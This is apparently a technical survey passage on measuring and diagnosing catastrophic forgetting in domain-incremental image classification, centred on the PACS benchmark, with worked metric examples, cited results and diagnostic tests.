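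Wang and colleagues define forward transfer differently. They take the accuracy on a domain straight after training on it and subtract the accuracy of a separate model trained on that domain alone. If separate models reached 91% on cartoons, 85% on paintings and 96% on photos, forward transfer would be the mean of −1, 3 and 2, or 1.3 points. This version measures whether earlier training helps the model learn a new domain, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measures what the model can do before it has seen the domain. *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022) also defines forward transfer against separate models, but averages over every task, including the first.

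Other papers change the averaging. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on detecting malicious code, averages the whole region above the diagonal for forward transfer, and every change below the diagonal for backward transfer. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), on real-world images, averages the raw accuracies below the diagonal and calls the result backward transfer. Applied to the same invented matrix, the definitions give these results:

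| Definition from | Backward transfer | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | −12.7 | 45.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | −12.7 | 1.3 |
| *FreeMOCA* | −9.7 | 50.8 |
| *The CLEAR Benchmark* | 82.0 | 50.8 |

A backward transfer of 82.0 would be impossible to interpret without the formula, so anyone comparing papers needs to check the definition in each.

Pretrained models complicate forward transfer further. *DIMoE-Adapters* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "Transfer" score, the accuracy on datasets the model has not trained on yet. Its method scores 69.3% on a sequence of eleven datasets, averaged over the last ten because the first has no Transfer score. CLIP, the pretrained model it starts from, averages 69.4% on the same ten datasets without any further training. The method therefore preserved CLIP's average accuracy on these datasets but did not improve it, which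 a reader can see only by comparing the two scores.

### The published PACS scores

Volpi and colleagues publish the bottom row of the matrix for PACS as means and standard deviations over five runs. The last two columns and the shortfall are calculated from their figures.

| | Sketches (learned 1st) | Cartoons (2nd) | Paintings (3rd) | Photos (4th) | Mean over domains | Mean over images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
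| Naive fine-tuning | 73.0 ± 2.9 | 71.4 ± 3.0 | 78.3 ± 1.6 | 98.8 ± 0.2 | 80.4 | 78.0 |
| Joint training | 93.6 ± 0.3 | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 88.4 ± 0.6 | 98.8 ± 0.2 | 92.9 | 92.7 |
| Shortfall | 20.6 | 19.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 14.7 |

The shortfall is easy to mistake for forgetting, which depends on the earlier rows of the matrix. Write J(j) for the accuracy of joint training on domain j. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

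J(j) − a(n, j) = [J(j) − a(j, j)] + [a(j, j) − a(n, j)]

The first bracket is accuracy the model never reached when it trained on the domain, and the second is accuracy it reached and later lost. In the invented matrix, if joint training scored 92% on paintings, the 12-point shortfall would be 4 points never learned and 8 points lost. The first bracket can be negative, because a model that has just trained on sketches alone may beat the joint model on sketches, and the shortfall then understates forgetting.

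Without the diagonal, readers cannot tell from the PACS scores how the 10.1 points on paintings divide. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, report average forgetting but no scores for individual domains. A complete matrix has only sixteen numbers per domain order, and publishing it would let readers calculate every measure in this section.

### Why the sketch score does not settle what makes sketches fragile

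Sketches had the largest shortfall, but they also came first, so the model went through three more stages of training after learning them. The shortfall could come from their position in the sequence, their appearance, or both. Photos had no shortfall, but they came last and are also the domain closest to the ImageNet pictures used for pretraining.

Cartoons lost almost as much accuracy as sketches, although the model learned them one stage later. The two shortfalls differ by 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points if the runs are independent, so the data do not show that sketches lost more accuracy. The small gap also counts against the idea that each further stage reduces accuracy by a similar amount.

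More experiments in the same domain order cannot separate the two explanations. *Does Continual Learning Equally Forget All Parameters?* (2023) also uses PACS with sketches first and photos last. *Complementary Domain Adaptation and Generalization for Unsupervised Continual Domain Shift Learning* (2023) lists PACS results for each domain order, but its later domains have no labels, so its scores are for a different problem.

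*Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* fine-tuned DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, on DomainNet's six domains in turn. Forgetting varied widely between domains, and the paper concluded that training order alone could not explain the variation.

Running all 24 orders would separate position from style on PACS. Four well-chosen orders do most of the work:

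| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sketches | Cartoons | Photos | Paintings |
| B | Cartoons | Paintings | Sketches | Photos |
| C | Paintings | Photos | Cartoons | Sketches |
| D | Photos | Sketches | Paintings | Cartoons |

Each domain appears once in every position and directly follows each other domain exactly once, so the design is a balanced Latin square. Rotating a single order also balances positions, but it leaves most adjacent pairs unchanged. For example, if the order of Volpi and colleagues is rotated, cartoons come directly after sketches in three of the four sequences, so any effect specific to that step would remain mixed with the other effects.

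Random orders do not guarantee balance either. In the five DomainNet orders listed in *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts* (2025), the Quick Draw doodles never come first or last. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a method retains doodles through a full sequence, or how much it forgets when doodles are the final domain.

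### Counting domains or counting images

The last column in the table of PACS scores pools all test images, so the large sketch domain counts for more than the others. Volpi and colleagues do not state their split, so the figures rest on the assumption that each test set is proportional to the size of its domain. This is roughly true under the random 80/20 split in *Using Diffusion Models as Generative Replay in Continual Federated Learning* (2024).

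Weighting each domain by its number of images lowers the naive score from 80.4% to 78.0%, because sketches are the largest domain and one of the lowest-scoring. The joint score barely changes, so the gap between the two grows from 12.5 to 14.7 points.

The choice of average can also reverse a ranking. A method that gains 5 points on sketches, loses 6 on photos and matches its rival elsewhere is 0.25 points worse when averaged over domains and about 1 point better when averaged over images. The mean over domains is the better default on PACS, since the number of sketches depends on what the dataset's builders could collect, not on how often users will encounter sketches. A hospital that knows how many scans come from each scanner has a good reason to weight by those numbers instead.

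### Good averages from poor models

Low forgetting can simply mean that the model had little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the digits rotated by a different angle, and showed each image once:

| Method | Final average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 53% | −8 points |
| EWC | 55% | −19 points |
| One small network per rotation | 56% | 0 points |
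| One network, all rotations shuffled together | 83% | – |

EWC had much worse backward transfer than naive fine-tuning but finished slightly ahead, because it had learned each rotation better. Adding the losses back, as in the formula for best accuracy, shows that EWC reached about 73% on each rotation straight after training on it, compared with about 61% for naive fine-tuning. The separate networks could not forget anything, but each had only a twentieth of the hidden units and saw only 1,000 images, so they finished far behind the shuffled run.

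The same effect appears on PACS in a milder form. Without replay, FOGO, the optimizer proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, had average forgetting of 6.8 points, compared with 9.4 for the related optimizer Muon, but both finished at about 88% accuracy. FOGO's best accuracies must have averaged about 93.0% and Muon's about 94.9%, so FOGO also learned each domain slightly less well.

Chaudhry and colleagues therefore pair forgetting with intransigence, the inability to learn something new. For each new task, they subtract the sequential model's accuracy on that task from the accuracy of a model trained on all the data so far. A 2023 survey also titled *Class-incremental learning* found that plain fine-tuning had the lowest intransigence of the methods it compared, because nothing restricted its learning.

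The forgetting measure is easier to interpret on PACS, where the set of classes stays fixed, than in class-incremental learning. The 2020 survey *Class-incremental learning* favors average accuracy in the class-incremental setting because part of the drop in accuracy on old classes comes from the model having to choose among more classes.

A mean over domains can also hide a collapse on one of them, since scores of 98% on three domains and 26% on the fourth still average 80%. Reporting the lowest domain score next to the mean exposes this without further evaluation. In the experiment by Volpi and colleagues, the lowest score for naive fine-tuning is 71.4%, on cartoons.

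Accuracy on a single domain has a similar weakness. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that a difference in accuracy cannot separate forgetting from confusion between similar classes, and proposes tracking how the predictions for individual examples change at each stage. On PACS this only requires saving the predicted class scores for every test image after every stage. The saved scores would show, for example, whether the newly misclassified dog sketches were all predicted as horses or spread over the other six classes.

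### Reference runs

Three reference runs make a PACS result interpretable. The gap between naive fine-tuning and joint training shows how much a method could gain under the chosen protocol. Training a separate model on each domain shows how well the network can learn that domain alone. A method needs to match that performance before its low forgetting counts as a success.

Joint training is a reference point, but Volpi and colleagues note that it is not necessarily an upper bound. In their digit experiments, it reached 89.9% on SVHN, while naive fine-tuning with domain randomization reached 91.4% when SVHN came last. The sequential model had the advantage of training most recently on SVHN and of using randomized images, which the joint run apparently did not use. A method that relies on stronger image transformations should therefore be compared with a joint baseline that uses the same transformations.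 Otherwise, part of its apparent recovery from forgetting is just the benefit of better augmentation.

Volpi and colleagues also report a cumulative version, which trains on the first domain, then on the first two together, and so on. On digits it stayed within about 1.3 points of joint training. It needs more storage and compute, but it shows what a team could achieve by keeping every image and continuing to train the existing model.

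### Reading the ± figures

The standard deviation measures how much individual runs vary, and the standard error of the mean over k independent runs is smaller by a factor of √k. For naive fine-tuning on sketches, a standard deviation of 2.9 points over five runs gives a standard error of 1.3 points, so the shortfall of 20.6 points is much larger than the variation between runs would explain. This calculation covers only one domain order.

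Results can vary much more across domain orders than within a single order. With a replay method on the digit sets, Volpi and colleagues found a standard deviation on SYN of 0.1 or 0.2 points within a single order and 2.5 points across all 24 orders. On MNIST-M, it was 0.3 or 1.2 points within an order and 3.7 points across orders.

Nguyen and colleagues ran each method six times on PACS, using three domain orders with two random seeds each. Naive fine-tuning ended at 83.3 ± 1.7% accuracy with 15.5 ± 3.9 points of forgetting, and EWC ended at 83.9 ± 4.3% with 13.9 ± 6.6 points. The differences between the methods, 0.6 points of accuracy and 1.6 of forgetting, are much smaller than the spreads. The six runs are also not independent samples of domain order, because each order appears twice.

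Comparing methods within each order removes much of this variation. For each order, the experimenter averages each method's scores over seeds and subtracts one method's average from the other's, then computes the mean and standard deviation of these differences across orders. With only three orders, the mean difference has to exceed about 2.5 standard deviations before a 95% confidence interval excludes zero, assuming roughly normal differences. The threshold falls to about 1.2 standard deviations with five orders and about 0.4 with all 24. Extra seeds reduce the noise within each order, but they cannot show whether a gain holds in untested orders.

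## Why learning a new domain lowers accuracy on old ones

When a network trained on sketches is then trained on photos, its accuracy on sketches can fall for several reasons. Gradient updates change the weights it uses to classify sketches, in both the feature extractor and the final classifier. In networks with batch normalization, the running averages of feature means and variances also shift towards the photos, and would do so even if the weights were frozen. Separate tests isolate these effects, which is useful because a fix for one may do little for another.

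### When a step on photos raises the loss on sketches

The gradient g of the sketch loss L at the current weights θ points in the direction in which L rises fastest. A training step on photos changes the weights to θ − ηu, where η is the learning rate and u is the update. In plain gradient descent, u is the gradient of the photo loss. Because the step moves against u, it tends to lower L when u and g point the same way and to raise L when they point in opposite directions.

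The slope itself changes as the weights move, so the exact condition has to allow for curvature. A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. For such a loss,

L(θ − ηu) ≥ L(θ) − η⟨g, u⟩ − (βη²/2)‖u‖²

Here ⟨g, u⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared entries of u. The term with the inner product is the change that a constant slope would give, and the last term is the most that curvature can subtract from it. The right-hand side exceeds L(θ) when −η⟨g, u⟩ is larger than (βη²/2)‖u‖². Dividing by −η reverses the inequality and gives the condition that Nguyen and colleagues prove:

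⟨g, u⟩ < −(βη/2)‖u‖²

Whenever this holds, a single step on photos must raise the loss on sketches.

If a model has two weights, with g = (1, 0.5), u = (−1, 1), β = 10 and η = 0.01, the inner product of g and u is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Since ‖u‖² is 2, the threshold is −(10 × 0.01 / 2) × 2 = −0.1. The inner product is below the threshold, so the sketch loss must rise by at least 0.005 − 0.001 = 0.004.

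With η = 0.1 the threshold drops to −1 and the condition fails, but this does not make the larger step safer. Smoothness also gives an upper bound, with a plus sign on the curvature term, and together the two bounds allow the old-domain loss to change by anything from −0.05 to +0.15. The condition is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary.

The condition usually fails at the first photo step, because a model that has just finished training on sketches is near a minimum of the sketch loss, where g is close to zero. Suppose the sketch loss is 5w² for a single weight w, which gives β = 10, and each photo step increases w by 0.01, starting from zero (u = −1, η = 0.01). The first step raises the sketch loss to 0.0005 even though the condition does not hold. At the second step g is 0.1, so the inner product is −0.1, below the threshold of −0.05, and the condition now holds. The loss grows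 with the square of the number of steps, reaching 0.05 after 10 steps and 5 after 100. In real training the photo updates shrink as the model learns the photos, so the growth levels off.

Nguyen and colleagues measured gradient conflict on CIFAR-10. They removed 90% of the training images from five of the ten classes, trained a ResNet-18, and compared the gradients of the common and rare classes every ten steps. The cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions and 1 for identical ones, stayed at about −0.1. For roughly the first 200 steps, the common classes dominated the updates, and single steps raised the loss on held-out images of the rare classes by up to 0.10. Once the model had mostly learned the common classes, the rare ones began to dominate and the loss on the common classes started rising instead. Even a mild conflict can therefore do measurable harm. The experiment varied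 how often classes appeared, not the visual style, so it does not measure the conflict between photos and sketches.

The same measurement is easy to run on PACS. The experimenter sets aside a few hundred sketches and, at every tenth step of the photo stage, records ⟨g, u⟩ and the sketch loss before and after the step. These sketches serve only for measurement, so training still follows the rule against keeping old data. With Adam, u should be the actual weight change divided by −η, not the raw gradient.

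### Why mixed training repairs the damage

Joint training can also take steps that harm sketches, but sketches remain in the data and pull the weights back. Let p be the share of sketches in the training data and h the gradient of the photo loss. The update from all the data is u = (1 − p)h + pg, so

⟨g, u⟩ = (1 − p)⟨g, h⟩ + p‖g‖²

The last term is never negative, so it can only lower the sketch loss. For small steps, the sketch loss rises only if ⟨g, h⟩ < −(p / (1 − p))‖g‖².

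In the two-weight example, with h = (−1, 1), ⟨g, h⟩ is −0.5 and ‖g‖² is 1.25. If half the data are sketches, ⟨g, u⟩ is 0.375 and the sketch loss falls. If only 20% are sketches, ⟨g, u⟩ is −0.15 and the loss rises. The break-even share is about 29%. With no sketches in the data, small steps raise the sketch loss whenever ⟨g, h⟩ is negative.

Mixed training also corrects itself, because the sketch gradient usually grows as the sketch loss rises. If g doubles in the 20% case, the conflict term doubles from −0.4 to −0.8 but the protective term quadruples from 0.25 to 1.0, so the next step lowers the sketch loss again.

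This correction disappears when old data never return. Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this for momentum, the decaying sum of past gradients that many optimizers use to choose their steps. At each step the optimizer multiplies the sum by a factor μ and adds the new gradient. Let b be the sum's component in some direction useful for sketches. If new batches add at least κ > 0 in that direction on average, b settles at κ/(1 − μ) or higher. If they add nothing or push the other way, the expected value of b shrinks at least as fast as μ, μ², μ³ and so on.

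With μ = 0.95, one of the values they used on PACS, a contribution of 0.1 per step keeps b at 2 or more. With no contribution, b loses half its value after 14 steps and 99% after 90, and the photo stage in their protocol lasts about 630 steps. For the rest of the stage, almost nothing in the update counters steps that lower accuracy on sketches, and the harm already done to the weights remains.

The result assumes that photos contribute nothing in the useful direction. On PACS they probably contribute something, since a feature that tells photographed horses from dogs can also help with drawn ones, so the decay is a worst case. Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that the lasting damage matters more on PACS than brief conflicts within a domain. When they switched off the part of their optimizer, FOGO, that corrects conflicts among recent updates, average forgetting rose only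 from 6.8 to 6.9 points. They credit most of the retention to the part that protects directions saved from earlier domains.

### Lost features or a mismatched classifier

When a model loses accuracy on sketches after training on photos, its backbone may no longer produce features that separate drawn dogs from drawn horses, or the features may still separate them but the classifier no longer maps them to the right classes. Zhou and colleagues count both as sources of forgetting in domain-incremental learning. In their example, a model trained on photos is then trained on Quick Draw doodles. Its features shift towards those useful for doodles, and the classifier adjusts to the shifted features. Both changes lower its accuracy on photos.

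A network can lose accuracy even when its features keep all their information. As an extreme case, suppose the order of its 512 features were shuffled and the classifier left unchanged. The classifier would multiply each weight by the wrong feature and accuracy would fall to about chance, although the features would contain the same information as before. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) use this case in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* to argue that ordinary accuracy can exaggerate what a network has lost.

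A linear probe measures representation forgetting. The experimenter freezes the backbone saved right after training on the old domain, trains a new linear classifier on its features using that domain's training images, and scores it on that domain's test images. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with the final backbone. Representation forgetting is the drop in probe accuracy between the two. The rest of the model's accuracy loss on the old domain comes from a mismatch between its features and its classifier.

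In the invented PACS matrix, accuracy on sketches fell from 94% to 72%. If the probe scored 95% after the sketch stage and 88% at the end, the features would account for 7 of the 22 lost points and the mismatch for the other 15.

Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, then on indoor scenes, bird species and flower species. Under naive fine-tuning, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily, but probe accuracy fell much less and came close to that of two methods designed to prevent forgetting. One was EWC. The other was Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which penalises the model when its outputs drift from those of the earlier model. A setting of EWC with a very strong penalty kept the most ImageNet accuracy by either measure, but at a price on the new tasks:

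| Accuracy just after learning | Scenes | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 56.9% | 54.5% | 89.3% |
| EWC, strong penalty | 42.1% | 38.3% | 79.1% |

Their results don't carry over directly to PACS. In their experiments, each task had its own output layer, which stayed fixed while the backbone kept changing, making a mismatch between the two especially likely. In domain-incremental learning on PACS, a single classifier for the same seven classes keeps training along with the backbone. It can partly adapt to the changing features, but it adapts to them as they appear on the newest domain.

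*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) also measures how much of the change in features is a simple rearrangement. It fits a linear map from the new features back to the old ones, then applies the probe trained on the old features. On tasks made from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the probe without the map lost the most accuracy under plain gradient descent and EWC. The map restored most of the accuracy, but recovery was complete only with LwF. Much of the old information was therefore still present in a form the old probe could not use, while a smaller part was either lost or no longer readable by a linear classifier.

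On PACS, the probe is more informative when compared with a probe on the ImageNet weights from which training started, because a pretrained backbone may separate sketch classes fairly well before it has trained on any sketches. If that baseline probe scored 86% in the example above, sketch training had raised probe accuracy by 9 points, and the final model, at 88%, kept only 2 of them.

A single probe trained on images from all four domains tests whether one classifier can work for all of them. Separate probes for each domain could all score 90% even if no single classifier could do so on every domain, because the same feature might indicate "horse" in sketches and "dog" in photos. The shared probe also shows how well the final backbone would perform with an ideal classifier.

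Measuring how far features have moved does not require training a probe. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* stores a short summary of every class in every domain, passes it through the current model, and computes its cosine distance from a fixed reference for the class. On PACS that would give up to 28 distances, one per pair of class and domain, and could show that drawn houses moved more than drawn dogs. The paper uses the distance as a stand-in for the risk of forgetting. But distance alone cannot distinguish harmful movement from harmless movement, because the shuffled features in the extreme case would have moved a long way without losing anything.

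### Batch-normalization statistics that describe the wrong domain

At test time, batch normalization turns each internal signal x into (x − m)/s, where m and s are the running mean and standard deviation. Sketches in PACS are mostly thin dark lines on white, while photos fill the frame with darker and more varied colours.

Suppose a signal that tracks brightness has mean m = 0.9 and standard deviation s = 0.2 on sketches, and m = 0.45 and s = 0.25 on photos. Blank paper, with x = 1.0, normalizes to (1.0 − 0.9)/0.2 = 0.5 with the sketch statistics and (1.0 − 0.45)/0.25 = 2.2 with the photo statistics. The next layer was trained on sketches when blank paper gave values near 0.5, but with the photo statistics it receives 2.2, even though the image and the weights are the same.

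The running averages change quickly. In a common setting, each new batch contributes 10%, so after 44 batches of photos the weight of the sketch value falls below 1%. The averages change even when the learning rate is zero, because they depend on the images that pass through the network in training mode, not on the gradient.

The test is to replace the statistics, leave every weight unchanged, and measure accuracy on the old domain again. In *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Kalb and Beyerer (2023) trained a network to label every pixel of clear daytime street scenes from Cityscapes, then fine-tuned it on scenes at night or in rain, fog or snow, with the same 19 classes. They then recomputed the statistics by passing old and new images through the network. The scores below are in points of mean intersection-over-union, which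 measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, with 100 being perfect.

| Fine-tuned on | Drop on clear scenes, random starting weights | Points regained | Drop on clear scenes, ImageNet starting weights | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 26.1 | 12.7 | 19.1 | 7.4 |
| Rain | 33.2 | 19.4 | 22.5 | 8.1 |
| Fog | 28.0 | 5.8 | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| Snow | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.8 | 9.7 |

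With random starting weights, recomputing the statistics alone recovered between a fifth and almost three fifths of the lost performance. With ImageNet weights, which PACS experiments normally use, it recovered between 9% and 39%. As a control, Kalb and Beyerer also tested a network that had trained on both domains together before the fine-tuning. Its score on the old domain fell by only 0.5 to 3.3 points, and recomputing the statistics changed that score by less than a point, so the procedure does not raise scores when little has been forgotten.

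The interpretation of the result depends on which replacement statistics are used. Reloading the averages saved after the sketch stage is simplest, but they were computed with the old weights and may fit the new ones poorly. Recomputing them on sketches with the final weights gives the best match and the clearest diagnosis. Either option requires the domain label in deployment. The mixture that Kalb and Beyerer used needs no label, but it applies one set of averages to both domains.

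*Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (2021) argues mathematically that normalising old images with the new dataset's statistics makes the network's later signals more variable and therefore less stable. This happens where signals vary more on the old domain than on the new one, because a normalisation layer's output variance scales with the old domain's variance divided by the new one's. Where signals vary less on the old domain, the layer shrinks differences that the network relied on.

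*One-Shot Domain Incremental Learning* (2024) studies the most extreme case, a new domain with only one image. Copies of that image dominate the batch, so the mean follows it and the variance falls almost to zero. Normalizing by such a small variance produces very large signals, and accuracy falls on both domains. The paper proposes keeping the running averages of the mean and variance at their values from before the new domain. *An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions* (2022) instead corrects the statistics for the current weather.

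Changes in the running averages cannot explain all forgetting. When Nguyen and colleagues froze the averages on PACS, naive fine-tuning still produced 15.5 points of forgetting. Kalb and Beyerer tested SegFormer, a pixel-labelling transformer that relies on layer normalization, and it still lost between 11 and 16 points on clear scenes. Volpi and colleagues do not say how they treated the averages on PACS, so changes in them may explain part of their 20.6-point shortfall on sketches.

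### Where in the network the change happens

Kalb and Beyerer used layer stitching to find which layers cause the forgetting. They passed old-domain images through the first few layers of the fine-tuned network, then through the remaining layers of the original network. If the combined network still performs well, those early layers have not changed in a way that matters for the old domain. Repeating this at every depth shows where the score falls.

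Most of the drop in the score came in the first layers, which respond to colour, edges and fine texture. The score rose again after the first block of the backbone, so some of the more abstract features were still usable, and then declined steadily with depth. In class-incremental studies, by contrast, the early layers are usually stable and most of the damage is near the output. Wiewel and Yang found the same contrast between domain-incremental and class-incremental learning in a small network.

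Applying strong random colour changes while training the network on clear scenes removed most of the early drop in score. With one set of changes, the score fell by 16.2 points instead of 26.1 after fine-tuning on night scenes. Recomputing the statistics then regained only 3.7 points, and on fog it lowered the score by 4.5. This supports the idea that much of the damage began with low-level features tuned to one domain's colours, which then shifted the averages in later layers.

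The pattern may differ on PACS, because ImageNet weights already provide general early features. Kalb and Beyerer found a smaller drop at the early layers of pretrained networks, and Nguyen and colleagues reserve more of FOGO's memory for the deeper layers because they consider domain-specific drift stronger there. Stitching a PACS network at five or six depths would show which layers forget under a given protocol.

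### How far apart the domains are

A larger visual change seems likely to cause more forgetting, because the weights have to move further. Volpi and colleagues start from this idea and report that forgetting in their simulated street scenes was most severe when visual conditions changed drastically, so they built their test sequences from changes in both city and weather. In their mildest sequence, from clear scenes to sunset to morning, their methods for reducing forgetting gained less over naive fine-tuning, perhaps because there was less lost accuracy to recover.

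A change of country can be enough to cause forgetting, even when the classes stay the same. In *SimCS*, Alfarra, Cai and colleagues (2022) trained a model on street scenes from Germany, India, the United States and Switzerland, in that order, and it forgot the earlier datasets. After naive training on all four, the model scored 40.1, 37.9, 35.1 and 48.9 points respectively, with the highest score on the most recent dataset.

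Kalb and Beyerer's results complicate the idea that more distant domains cause more forgetting. Before any fine-tuning, their network trained on clear-weather images scored 33.4 points on fog, 30.4 on rain, 23.1 on snow and 10.5 on night. Night was the most distant domain by that measure, but fine-tuning on it caused the least forgetting (26.1 points), and fine-tuning on rain caused the most (33.2).

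Part of the explanation may be that night scenes have about as much fine detail as clear scenes, while rain and snow scenes have much more, so the early layers needed to change less. The network also learned night scenes less well, reaching 43.6 points compared with at least 57.7 on the others. Initial accuracy on a new domain is therefore a poor predictor of how much training on it will lower accuracy on old ones. For PACS, this means a low score on cartoons after the sketch stage does not indicate how much accuracy on sketches will fall during the cartoon stage.

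Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning*, report what looks like the opposite result. They ran six class-incremental methods on CIFAR-100, adding new classes at each stage. In one version, every stage used the original photos. In the other, a style-transfer network gave each stage its own visual style.

| Method | Forgetting, one style | Forgetting, new style per stage | Average accuracy, one style | Average accuracy, new style per stage |
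|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 59.4 | 26.0 | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| BiC | 42.8 | 16.0 | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| MEMO | 16.9 | 7.6 | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| LwF | 49.4 | 23.5 | 50.5% | 48.0% |
| DER | 40.3 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| L2P | 4.4 | 13.5 | 91.4% | 61.4% |

Five methods forgot far less when the style changed, and the same five did so on DomainNet. Their average accuracy changed much less than their forgetting did, by between −3.5 and +9.5 points on CIFAR-100. Some of the drop in forgetting therefore occurred because the models had less accuracy to lose, since Chen and Zhou note that the restyled images were harder and later stages started from lower accuracy. This doesn't explain the whole drop, because they also found much less forgetting on the first stage alone. The exception was L2P, which trains only small prompts attached to a frozen network. Chen and Zhou suggest that these prompts overfit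 to unfamiliar styles.

One proposed explanation is that each style gets its own region of feature space and that training on different styles changes different weights. For iCaRL, a measure of how much the heavily updated weights overlapped between stages fell from 73.5 to 56.0.

The two findings are compatible because style plays a different role in each problem. In a PACS version of Chen and Zhou's experiment, dogs and elephants would appear only as sketches, and giraffes and guitars only as cartoons. A sketch at test time could then only be a dog or an elephant. The model could use style to identify the training stage, which would remove much of the confusion between old and new classes that causes most errors in class-incremental learning.

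In domain-incremental learning every class appears in every style, so an image's style gives no hint of its class. Putting sketches and photos in separate regions of feature space may still protect the sketch features, but a single classifier then has to assign two distant groups of dogs to the same class, and it sees only one of them while training on photos. The forgetting comes from the change of style, since without it the model would just train further on the same kind of images and have little to forget. In Chen and Zhou's experiments, by contrast, the new classes already caused forgetting before any change of style.

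### Which test to run first

All the tests need a saved copy of the network after each domain and some old images kept for measurement. It makes sense to start with the batch-normalization statistics, because recomputing them takes one pass through the images and no training. If they are left wrong, the next test, a probe on the network's features, can make intact weights look damaged. For networks without running averages, such as most vision transformers, the probe can come first.

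| Test on the old domain | Result | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute statistics on old images, keep all weights | Accuracy returns to about its earlier level | The statistics moved, and the weights are largely intact |
| | Accuracy recovers partly or not at all | Weight changes also matter, so run the probe |
| Probe before and after the later domains | Probe score holds | The classifier no longer matches the features |
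| | Probe score falls | The features lost information, so stitch the layers |
| One probe for all domains | Well below the separate probes | The features suit each domain but not a shared classifier |
| Layer stitching | Score falls at the first layers | Colour and texture features changed |
| | Score falls only at deeper layers | More abstract features changed |

Logging the gradients comes last because it requires repeating the training on the new domain. The log shows when forgetting happens. If the old domain's loss jumps within the first few dozen steps, lowering the learning rate is the first thing to try. If the loss climbs steadily while ⟨g, u⟩ stays negative, the two domains require conflicting changes to the shared weights, and a smaller learning rate will mostly slow both forgetting and learning.

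## Why sketches are hard to transfer to and from

Domain generalization tests measure how hard it is to transfer to sketches, separately from the effect of training order. Li and colleagues ran the first such tests on PACS in 2017, training an ImageNet-pretrained AlexNet on three domains and testing it on the fourth. It scored 87.7% on unseen photos, 63.3% on paintings, 63.1% on cartoons and 54.1% on sketches. The other eight methods they compared also scored lowest on sketches.

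ImageNet features worked worst on sketches. When Li and colleagues retrained only the final layer, the model scored 46.4% on sketches. Training the other layers as well added 7.7 points on sketches, 6.9 on cartoons, 3.5 on paintings and 0.9 on photos. Training on paintings, cartoons and photos therefore improved the network's features for sketches, but not enough to close the gap with the other domains.

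### How the 2017 study measured the shift

Li and colleagues first compared the domains' features. They passed each domain's images through a pretrained network, averaged the features, and rescaled the averages into positive numbers that sum to one. They then compared the numbers for a training domain, p, with those for the test domain, q, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

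The result is zero when the two sets of numbers are identical and grows as they diverge. The average shift over all pairs of training and test domains was clearly larger for PACS than for VLCS, which contains only photos.

This measure depends on direction. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.37 one way and 0.51 the other. It also depends on the mix of classes, because it averages over all images in a domain. Sketches include few houses and people, so part of their distance from the other domains may come from the class mix rather than drawing style.

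Li and colleagues also trained a classifier within each domain to estimate a rough upper bound on accuracy, then subtracted the accuracy of a model trained on the other domains. The average drop was 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS. Adding these drops to the average cross-domain accuracies (67.1% and 72.0%) implies upper bounds of about 87% and 82%, so PACS was easier than VLCS within a domain but harder across domains.

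"Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization" introduced PACS and a method that lets every layer keep partly separate weights for each training domain. The paper measured how much the domains shared by computing a rank from 1 to 3 for each layer. At rank 1, the three training domains use the same weights up to a scaling factor, and at rank 3, each needs its own. The domains shared heavily in the first three layers and little in the last three. In the fifth layer, they shared more when sketches were held out than when sketches were among the training domains.

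Early layers are probably shared more across the four styles than later layers because they detect edges, which all four styles contain, while later layers combine edges into parts of objects. A photographed ear is a shaded patch of fur and a drawn ear may be two lines, so a detector for one may not respond to the other. The early layers may also be more similar than the task requires, because every version started from the same ImageNet weights and was trained at a low learning rate.

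### Whether sketches are still the hardest domain

Using ResNet-50, a deeper network, raised every score and brought the scores on sketches much closer to those on cartoons. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) lists results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021 for DomainBed, a widely used test suite. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) report different scores for the same plain training. The second paper also tests mixture-of-experts networks, which send inputs through different sub-networks. In *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights a model reached after steps on each training domain.

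| Results from | Training | Paintings | Cartoons | Photos | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AlexNet, plain | 63.3% | 63.1% | 87.7% | 54.1% |
| *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* | ResNet-50, plain | 84.7% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% |
| *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* | ResNet-50, plain | 81.8% | 82.6% | 94.7% | 77.4% |
| *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* | Plain | 86.2% | 76.0% | 95.9% | 77.1% |
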